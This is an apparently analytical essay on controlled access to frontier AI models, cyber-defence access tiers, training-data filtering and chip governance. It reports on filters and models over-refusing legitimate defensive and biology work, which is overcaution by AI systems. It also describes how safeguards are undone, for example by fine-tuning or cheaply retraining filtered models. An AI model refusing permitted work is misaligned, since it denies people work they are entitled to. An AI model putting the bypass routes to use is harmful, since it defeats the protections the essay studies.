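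Shevlane doubts that a developer could publish enough information for good uses without also enabling bad ones, because both rely on the same know-how. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code, which produced the text, because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

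A hosted model needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. Developers can try to protect a model that runs on the customer's machine, for example by encrypting its weights so that it works only with a secret key, but Shevlane expects hosting to work much better.

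Controlled access is older than AI. Some laboratories sell DNA made to order but keep the equipment that makes it. The DNA helps medical researchers but could also help someone build a biological weapon. Shevlane notes that these laboratories have to screen their orders.

### What stands between the user and the model

By late 2026, a hospital that wanted Anthropic's less restricted security features had to prove its identity first. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. The applicant needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identities, and since September 2026 it has required individuals in its equivalent programme to log in with a hardware security key, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The key is a small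 physical device, so a thief who has only the password can't log in.

The customer then accepts rules of use. OpenAI considered some early uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. Anthropic's programme bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data for everyone. By default, approved organisations may use it only for their own security work, not their clients'. A gang would ignore these rules, but breaking them gives the company grounds to close the gang's account.

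Filters check what customers ask. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user is told. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Companies also train the main model to refuse some requests, so it would still refuse some without the filters.

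Monitoring is needed because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Questions about a network may each look like ordinary maintenance but together look like a break-in. Anthropic had already caught the espionage campaign of 2025 through monitoring when it introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days. It promised to log every time staff looked at this data and not to train new models on it. The rule has a drawback for honest customers. A hospital's requests may describe the weak points of its own network, and a foreign company would hold that description for a month. Anthropic has since exempted some business customers and is developing a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls.

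Finally, the company can sort customers into tiers and relax some filters for those it trusts more. The other layers make this practical, because the company must know who a customer is and be able to monitor their use before it can safely give them more access.

Together, these layers mean that users don't get a copy of the model or the freedom to alter it, and most customers can't use it unobserved. The owner can also withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. Hosting can restore some of what users lose without the weights. Shevlane suggests that a developer could fine-tune a model for a customer after checking the proposed changes, or run an outside researcher's analysis on the model and send back the results. None of the layers is perfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every bypass, so it aims to make bypasses take enough time and resources that it can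 detect them before anyone uses them widely.

### The same request from two people

Even a perfect filter can't detect a sender's intentions. If the hospital and the gang both ask for the flaws in the same commercial program, their requests may be identical. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage through access to AI, lists offensive and defensive skills side by side and finds considerable overlap.

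A company can still allow some tasks and block others. When Anthropic updated its public model to Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it allowed the model to find flaws but not to write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in. Partly because of this change, the new filters blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. The distinction favours defenders, who can often fix a flaw without exploiting it.

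Allowing users to find flaws but not to write exploits doesn't fully separate defenders from gangs. A gang that learns of an unknown flaw has done an important part of its work, and might write the exploit itself or find someone else to do it. Defenders sometimes need exploits too, to prove that a suspected flaw is real and decide which of many to fix first. Forbidding exploits hinders these defenders, but allowing exploits for everyone helps the gang. The company can avoid this choice only by considering who is asking.

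### Favouring the defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It criticises developers for judging a capability by how people could misuse it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Attackers may get a strong model anyway, and if defenders have nothing comparable, organisations become steadily easier to attack, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

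It proposes three approaches, which become stricter as a model's capabilities grow:

- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, developers should encourage wide use, including through open release, early access and financial help. They would have little oversight of what users did.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, they should check identities and give different users different functions. This takes more administration, and legitimate defenders may have to wait.
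- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give poorly resourced hackers the skills of a state, they should admit only a few selected defenders. Everyone else would remain exposed if an attacker obtained something similar.

To choose between them, developers would rate the model on a scale from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that scored 2 in one area and 5 in another would count as a 5. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that these scores are only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how easily attackers and defenders can use the model.

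Developers would also assess each defender's importance and its ability to use the model securely. In the report's example of tiered access, makers of operating systems and major security companies get nearly unrestricted access, smaller security firms and independent researchers get partial access, and everyone else gets an ordinary model with its safeguards in place.

A good reason to start with large software companies is that their repairs to widely used programs can protect every hospital that installs the updates, including hospitals in countries they have never considered. A hospital with its own access can protect mainly itself, but it may depend on old or unusual software that no large company is examining. *Asymmetry by Design* lists hospitals, schools and water utilities among the organisations that attackers often target and that can't afford good defences, and warns that restricted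 access may widen the gap between them and richer organisations.

One of its sample schemes would suit these organisations better. A government or other owner would keep a very capable model to itself and use it to run test attacks for other organisations, which would learn their weaknesses without using the model. A hospital in a poorer country would have to trust a foreign operator to attack its network, unless its own government had such a model.

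### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic started with something close to the "deny by default" approach. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

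Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by the company's own count. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and reporting them and repairing the software. A separate project at OpenAI gives some idea of the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. On 1 November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 1,885 issues in open-source software, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. Some of the issues may have been false alarms, and some patches may still have been awaiting review.

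On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It wrote that it needed highly robust safeguards before it could release the same capabilities generally, and that it did not yet have them and, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it launched Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough.

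Anthropic gave up some precision to make its safeguards strong. In tests that did not involve attempts to evade the filters, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. They also sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than it would like, and said it had prioritized a fast, safe release over precision. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. The customer's identity therefore determines what they may do with the model.

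A US government order suspended both models later that month, but Anthropic kept the same division in later versions. By November, according to its page on Claude Mythos 5.2, it offered this restricted model to vetted security teams and life scientists who applied through verification programmes. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by less than one percentage point. The test may contain few of the tasks that researchers in sensitive fields care about most.

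OpenAI built a similar arrangement, called Daybreak, with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters around them, so they can review code, analyse malicious software or respond to an attack. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. In August OpenAI introduced one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and reported how often each version completed a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing exploits or bypassing a login.

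| Version | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with its filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without the filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In the internal OpenAI test that produced these figures, the general model refused nearly all of the requests even after the company had removed the filters, so approval for Blue makes little difference to this kind of work. The test doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary defensive work, because OpenAI chose requests from the dangerous end of the range.

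The same month, OpenAI slowed development of its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, after finding large advances in the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. As it prepared to release Astra in September, the company said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had settled on much the same approach.

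### What it costs legitimate users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all customers, including many who never ask about viruses or network security. A biologist could expect a weaker model to answer most of the questions that mattered to her work. She would be no worse off than before the launch but would miss much of the improvement other customers received.

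A gene therapy researcher denied access might miss a useful improvement. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on one step in designing the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies. The models did better than software built for protein research, although nobody had trained them for the task. The company noted that the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

In August Anthropic updated its biology filters so that they intervened about 85% less often, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. It still sent virology requests that it considers dual-use to a weaker model. If the company could safely remove that many interventions, most of them had probably affected harmless questions. The first version was not necessarily a mistake, since the company could learn which questions were harmless partly by watching what people asked.

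Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic warns that even verified users may be refused help with work it allows. It aims to decide within two weeks on applications for its middle tier, which covers testing systems by attacking them, but says heavy demand has slowed reviews. A security team that applies during an attack would probably get an answer too late.

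Controlled access also limits outside researchers, including those who study whether the models are safe. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that limited access to models frequently held research back, and that different fields needed very different kinds of access. They recommended that companies build an interface for researchers that would give each project the access it needs without handing over the weights.

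These losses are easy to undercount, because a company can see a blocked request but not the flaw that a hospital failed to find as a result. The harm from an attack that a filter prevented is just as hard to see. Neither company has published an estimate that compares the two.

### Who can pass the vetting?

Requirements vary by tier, and Anthropic has published its own in detail. A "red team" (second row) is a group that tests an organisation's defences by attacking them with permission.

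| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work, login with more than a password, access keys replaced weekly |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit writing, by up to 75 people | Organisations only | The above, plus background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of skill or accreditation |
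| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, by up to 25 people | Organisations only | The above, plus stricter control of devices and a review in collaboration with the US government |

A *hospital* would need only the lowest tier, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The paperwork is modest, and the hospital can vouch for its own security controls, but it needs a paid account and staff to set up and maintain those controls. Anthropic planned to tighten the rules on 15 December 2026 by ending long-lived access keys and requiring a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). These rules are sensible because a gang could use a stolen hospital account to get the hospital's privileges, but they are hardest on hospitals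 with few, overworked technicians.

A *bank* could use the same tier for everyday defence. To have its own staff run test attacks, it would need proof of an established security programme, such as an international security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays people who report flaws. It would also need evidence of its team's skill and a listing in an official registry for its sector. A large commercial bank in Nairobi or Dhaka might well have all of this. A small rural lender probably wouldn't, and couldn't supply a registry listing if its country kept no registry.

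The rules fit a *national response team* less well, because these teams help other organisations during attacks and the programme by default covers only an organisation's own systems. A response team would probably need separate approval to work for others, and could then share only finished results that its staff had reviewed. Anthropic says these approvals take about a week. An outside testing firm without a recognised accreditation would need at least two testers with professional certificates in this kind of work, which could be difficult in a country with few certified testers.

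OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. OpenAI aimed to spend the subsidy within six months, starting in the United States, and to expand to partner countries soon afterwards. Its application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applicants may not qualify and promises no timetable. US government bodies have an easier route, since OpenAI said it would approve every one it verified for Daybreak Blue at half price.

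Neither company appears to have published a breakdown of admitted organisations by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many are from poorer countries. The new Glasswing members in June were based in more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name. It said that most of the members provide critical infrastructure to many others. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In September OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces but did not give their locations.

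Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If the figure were only 200,000, Glasswing and Daybreak together would have reached about 1% of them, though Anthropic's verification programme has also admitted an unpublished number. Vetting that takes weeks for each of a few hundred organisations would be hard to extend to the rest, even if they could all pass.

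### The power to choose

Vetting gives AI companies influence over who can defend themselves well. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. A security firm with excellent staff in a poorer country might still lose clients to a foreign rival that an AI company in San Francisco has approved for access.

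Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power, and replied that open release distributes power less widely than people assume. It lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how others use it, and the people who already have money, data and legal authority may gain the most. He compared this to selling handcuffs to the public, which doesn't give ordinary people the power to make arrests.

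The reply is stronger as a criticism of open release than as a defence of company control. A hospital that downloads a model can at least use it without permission. Shevlane accepted that private companies might make poor or unaccountable decisions, and wanted governments or independent bodies to set the standards. He also suggested a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. In practice, companies still make most of these decisions, though the US government takes part in some. Anthropic's rules let it reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

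Many hospitals may never need to apply for access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that its security partners would build the restricted model into products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair. OpenAI is also supplying its models through security companies, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A gang that bought such a product couldn't ask the model for an exploit, but it might still persuade the seller to scan someone else's program.

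## Can useful applications be shared without the dangerous capability?

A developer could avoid much of the work of vetting every customer by sharing something less than the full model, such as a product that does one job, a finished result, or a model trained without the dangerous material.

### The options that are ready now

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit sharing. The first is economic growth and development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets in the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's programme for 2030, are on track. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third is geopolitical. Leading AI states might share benefits to win allies and customers, to persuade other countries to follow safety rules, or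 to make losing an AI race less damaging.

Finished applications serve the development motive well and can also win allies, but they do little for self-determination.

Digital infrastructure is one of two kinds of help that Dennis and colleagues consider promising and low-risk enough to start at once, because most other forms of sharing depend on it. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Better connections also help people who never use AI, and leading states have a commercial reason to pay for them. A new connection lets people use any AI model on sale, but it has so many ordinary uses that few people would withhold it for that reason.

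The other option is narrow applications aimed at the development goals, in fields such as health care, farming and public services. Dennis and colleagues expect these to raise fewer dual-use concerns than general systems. Donors could pay for them through prizes, early-stage funds and advance market commitments like Gavi's.

Dennis and colleagues are cautious about sharing general systems because of two risks. Wider access makes misuse easier, for instance by governments that want intrusive surveillance or groups seeking weapons, and common security standards are harder to maintain among more varied users. Sharing the means of building AI could also bring more developers to the frontier, where competition might push them to cut safety testing. They think the harm from either risk could outweigh the benefits.

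They also consider sharing general systems without the most security-relevant capabilities. They write that this might be possible, but it could be hard in practice and the benefits could be limited. The difficulty and the loss of benefit depend on the application.

### A tool that reads malaria slides

A technician diagnoses malaria by counting the parasites in a stained drop of blood under a microscope. A program trained on labelled photographs of slides could do the counting for a clinic whose only technician has hundreds of slides waiting.

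A program that counts malaria parasites in photographs can be shared without sharing a dangerous capability. Its output is a number, so without changes, a stolen copy would only let someone count parasites. The thief could retrain it on other pictures, but training a similar program from scratch would not be much harder. A donor could give away the weights, the code and the photographs without worrying about who else got them.

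The remaining worries are medical. A program trained on slides prepared in one country might miss cases in another, and the clinic would still need a microscope, drugs and someone to prescribe them.

A supplier could fail to separate the useful application from the dangerous capability by building the tool on a general model, a problem Ho and colleagues saw in tools for checking data centres. A donor therefore has to ask whether the underlying model is narrow, because a narrow app can run on a general one.

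### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

Even a model with only narrow capabilities may be hazardous. Urbina and colleagues (2022) took a model built to design drugs and redirected it towards toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, stresses that nobody made or tested the molecules. The experiment showed that such a model is easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. Anyone who wanted to use the designs would still have to make the chemicals.

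Narrow AI tools can also be misused. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the ability that lets a specialised model design treatments for influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A repressive government could use a face-recognition system to track its critics.

The 1946 test for atomic activities, that they be harmless whatever the operator intends, works better than narrowness for deciding which AI applications to share. A tool that counts parasites passes that test, but one that designs molecules doesn't. Dennis and colleagues are probably right that narrow applications raise fewer concerns on average, but someone still has to check each one, and some of the most valuable may fail. A country with a neglected tropical disease might want a drug-discovery model more than almost any other AI tool. A donor worried about misuse could run the model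 itself and share the promising drug candidates.

### A general coding assistant

A coding assistant helps programmers write, explain and correct software. A small firm in Nairobi might use one to build a booking system for clinics or an accounting program in Swahili. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI has raised productivity more in software work than in manual work, so the gains could be large.

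A coding assistant built on a general model may contain knowledge about biological viruses that it doesn't need for writing accounting software, because the model learned from an enormous range of text. The assistant also has to follow code and spot mistakes, and people can use the same skill to find security flaws. A developer can try to remove the unnecessary knowledge, but removing the skill would make the assistant useless.

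Training a model to refuse questions about viruses leaves the knowledge in its weights, where someone with a copy can often recover it by fine-tuning. Some developers therefore try to keep the knowledge out through data filtering, which means removing documents on the dangerous subject from the model's data before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a thorough public test of filtering dual-use biology out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A quick search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from dual-use biology papers. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The classifier stage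 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

They then tested the models with questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The filtering was also hard to undo. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related biology text.

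O'Brien and colleagues also ran a less dramatic test that may matter more for benefit sharing. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a firm might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly weakened one of the leading alternative safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A university could probably adapt a filtered model to a local language without accidentally making it more dangerous.

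O'Brien and colleagues are open about the limits:

- **The models were small and weak.** They were less capable than other open models of similar size, and far from the frontier.
- **The test measured factual knowledge.** A model that knows fewer facts about dangerous biology is not necessarily less useful to someone planning harm, who may need other kinds of help.
- **A filtered model can use information it is given.** When a passage containing the answer came with the question, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could search for the same passage, so the model might add little.
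- **Filtering didn't stop unpleasant behaviour.** Other researchers had found that removing toxic text does not reliably prevent toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies.

### What the follow-ups found

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered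 models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for using the method on frontier models.

The filtered model kept its scores in biology and other subjects but did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, so it would be no use to a clinic. Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon covers a much smaller field than medicine, but vaccine researchers work in that field, and a model without the knowledge would be no use for that work either.

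Filters also make mistakes. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers must either leave in some dangerous text or discard some useful text. In its experiments on a model trained on Wikipedia, the mild filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

A developer could avoid part of this loss by training a model with removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to a language model. During training, text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language mainly changed the module for that subject. With a module switched off, the model performed on that module's subject much like a model trained without the corresponding text. A single training run could replace the five otherwise needed for five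 versions. A developer could then give everyone the version without the virology module and keep the full one for vetted vaccine laboratories.

This evidence is also early. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights and checked whether someone could restore the missing knowledge using only about half a million tokens of text. They expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover some of it.

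Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data gives less protection when an attacker can easily get that material. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and barely affected their other work. But retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 of computing, even in the largest model tested. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models.

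Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* at less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text. The difficulty of obtaining that text may be the main protection for language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used, together with its related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Protein models lack this protection because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or data.

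Filtering therefore seems more useful against a novice or a small gang than against a well-funded laboratory, which could collect the text itself.

Developers already filter training data to some extent, and some makers of open biology models leave out data on viruses, but practice varies. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported that it had filtered personal information and sexual content out of the training text for Beam, its open-weight model, and had left filters for specific harms to future work.

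### The part of the skill that filtering can't remove

These methods could make the Nairobi firm's coding assistant safer by removing knowledge of biological viruses, which the firm never uses. They are less useful against computer attacks. Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers, while knowledge of general computer code stayed in the main model. They measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, which doesn't show whether it would find fewer flaws in a real program. A model that understands code well may work out a flaw without having read about that type of attack.

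The coding assistant's useful and dangerous capabilities can therefore be only partly separated. A developer can remove specialist knowledge before sharing the weights, but the overlap between programming and hacking remains. That may be acceptable if the assistant is weak, but if it is very strong, the developer will probably want to host it and use the controls described earlier.

### A model that finds flaws

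An understaffed hospital and an extortion gang both want a model that finds flaws in software, the hospital to fix them and the gang to exploit them. The useful skill is also the dangerous one, so removing it would make the model safe but useless to the hospital.

The owner can still share what the model produces, such as the repairs from Project Glasswing. The United States already shares some security information this way. Dennis and colleagues report that it gives other governments, including China's, data from its tracking of objects in space to help prevent satellite collisions. The recipients get the warnings without the tracking system. Leading AI states would also protect themselves by paying for repairs abroad, since attacks on computer networks can spread across borders.

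Sharing software repairs can't replace the whole benefit of access to the model. Repairs may not reach the old or unusual software that some hospitals depend on, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, which puts hospitals that update slowly at greater risk. Hospital staff would also lose the chance to ask the model about their own network.

### How much of the benefit survives?

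Dennis and colleagues don't estimate how much of AI's total benefit each kind of application could provide, and a reliable estimate would require forecasting uses that don't yet exist. An invented example can at least show which assumptions matter. Suppose a country expects 30% of its gains from narrow tools, 60% from general assistants and 10% from finding software flaws.

| Form of sharing | Share of all expected gains | Part that survives separation | Gains delivered |
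|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools, such as the malaria reader | 30% | All | 30% |
| General assistants without dangerous specialist knowledge | 60% | Nine-tenths | 54% |
| Flaw-finding, shared as finished repairs | 10% | Half | 5% |

The country would receive 89% of the expected gains, or 35% if the supplier decided that even a filtered general assistant was too dangerous to share. That decision affects the result far more than how well the supplier shares repairs or how many narrow tools it offers. A country with many farmers and clinics but few office workers might expect 60% of its gains to come from narrow tools and 30% from assistants. Without the assistants, it would still receive 65%.

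The malaria reader example probably makes narrow tools look better than they are, because it treats the list of applications as fixed. With a general assistant, local programmers can build tools that no donor has thought of, and perhaps their own malaria reader too. A donor who supplies only finished tools has to guess what people will need.

### The price of staying dependent

Critics can object that recipients of finished applications remain customers, with no say in the technology. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a supplier withdraws a service that a country has planned around, the country could end up more vulnerable than before. The supplier could also threaten to withdraw the service to win concessions on other policies. Its terms might forbid recipients to build competing models or require them to use its data centres. Similarly, many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol,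 the 1997 climate treaty, came with intellectual property restrictions that made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions.

The supplier also chooses which problems to solve. Dennis and colleagues thought local developers might care more about regional diseases, local farming methods or indigenous knowledge.

Those who favor sharing only finished applications can reply that dependence may be necessary for safety. Poorer countries may suffer most if a dangerous capability spreads, so they also benefit from containing it. The risk that more developers at the frontier will cut corners is also hard to separate from self-determination, because a country that builds its own frontier models becomes another competitor, which is what some supporters of benefit sharing want. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this tension and point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions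 improved security but created lasting inequalities that countries without nuclear weapons increasingly resent.

The reply justifies much less dependence on suppliers than they might like. Safety doesn't require a health ministry to rent a program that reads malaria slides. The supplier could hand over the weights, code and photographs, and a local university could retrain the program on local slides. A supplier could also release the weights of a filtered assistant, if the knowledge filtered out was the only serious danger and would be hard to restore. Safety requires continued dependence only where the useful skill is itself dangerous, as with the flaw-finding model, or where a general model is too capable to release.

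Recipients could have more influence over the terms of sharing. Dennis and colleagues think suppliers will probably need to make commitments that others can hold them to, and want poorer countries to help design the schemes. They cite a UN count showing that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while the G7 members had joined all seven. A government with no part in setting the terms has little way of telling whether a supplier is withholding a capability for safety or for profit.

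## Do chips and expertise spread danger differently from access to a model?

A country that wants to build its own AI instead of renting a foreign company's needs chips and people who know how to use them. Neither the chips nor the expertise is dangerous at first, so the risk depends on what the recipients do later and how much control the supplier keeps.

| What the supplier shares | Can it withdraw this later? | Can it see how people use it? | Can it limit their use? | Can it stop them passing it on? |
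|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes, request by request | Partly, with filters and vetting | Mostly, though users may resell accounts or train imitations |
| Rented chips in the supplier's data centre | Yes | Partly: who rents them and how much they use | Partly, by checking customers | Partly, since a customer may resell the capacity |
| Chips shipped abroad | No, but it can withhold newer ones | Very little without inspections | Very little without special features in the chip | Partly, since chips are physical and scarce |
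| Released weights | No | No | No | No |
| Expertise | No | No | Only by choosing what to teach | No |

Chips shipped abroad fall between a hosted model and released weights in proliferation risk, largely because they are physical objects. A data centre that sells its chips to a smuggler loses them, whereas someone who passes on a model's weights keeps the original. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the argument that governments can detect and measure computing power and keep people from getting it, none of which is easy with a file.

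A supplier can't take back chips it has shipped, but it can refuse to sell the next generation, and the buyer then falls behind the frontier within a few years. This threat works only on buyers who want to be at the frontier. An extortion gang could keep running an open-weight model on a few old chips, with nobody monitoring its requests. A hospital could also use those chips to run a model without sending its patients' records abroad.

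Suppliers have the least control over expertise. A teacher can choose what to teach but can't see what former students do with it or stop them from teaching others.

### Trade as a reward for safety rules

Suppliers can set conditions before a sale even if they lose control afterward. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Its staff would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety rules for civilian AI and could enforce them.

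One version of the rules would require licences for training and releasing models that use more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies. MAGIC, the proposal for a single world developer, would have banned everyone else from training models above the same computing threshold, which is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used.

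The organisation could not punish anyone itself, but certified countries would refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips and models. Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If American regulators find that a country does not meet the agency's standards, they can ban its airlines from flying to the United States.

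Suppose a firm in Nairobi wants to sell its AI booking system to clinics in Germany. If Kenya had no certificate, the firm would lose those customers and might be unable to buy chips. Kenya's government would then have a commercial reason to adopt safety rules, even if it was not very worried about AI.

Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to write these trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Governments are often slow to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer the others to do it. If the restrictions were already law, a government would have to act to avoid enforcing them. But the arrangement would be harder to launch, and if a few large markets left, the others might weaken their laws too.

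A poor country that exports no AI products would suffer mainly from losing chips and models. It might lose them simply because its civil service was too small, as could also happen under the Frontier AI Collaborative's membership conditions. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation inspect companies for any government that asks, leaving the government to impose the legal penalties. They also want this organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits.

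Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, though, that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient to get chips, because exporting countries already consider other factors. A government that expected to fail on those factors would have little reason to seek the certificate.

### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, puts more weight on chips and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found that it followed the agency's safety and security rules. A country that failed could improve its own rules and ask again.

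Belfield thinks chips suit this role because few companies can make them. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could make the agreement work. The agreement would also leave most of the chip trade alone, since about one in every 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips.

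The agreement would start with a register of who owns the advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. If chips went missing, the register would show who had them last. Later, manufacturers would build in features that confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together, or let outsiders enforce rules remotely. Suppliers would then have some of the control over shipped chips that they have over rented ones, and buyers would lose some of the independence they bought the chips for.

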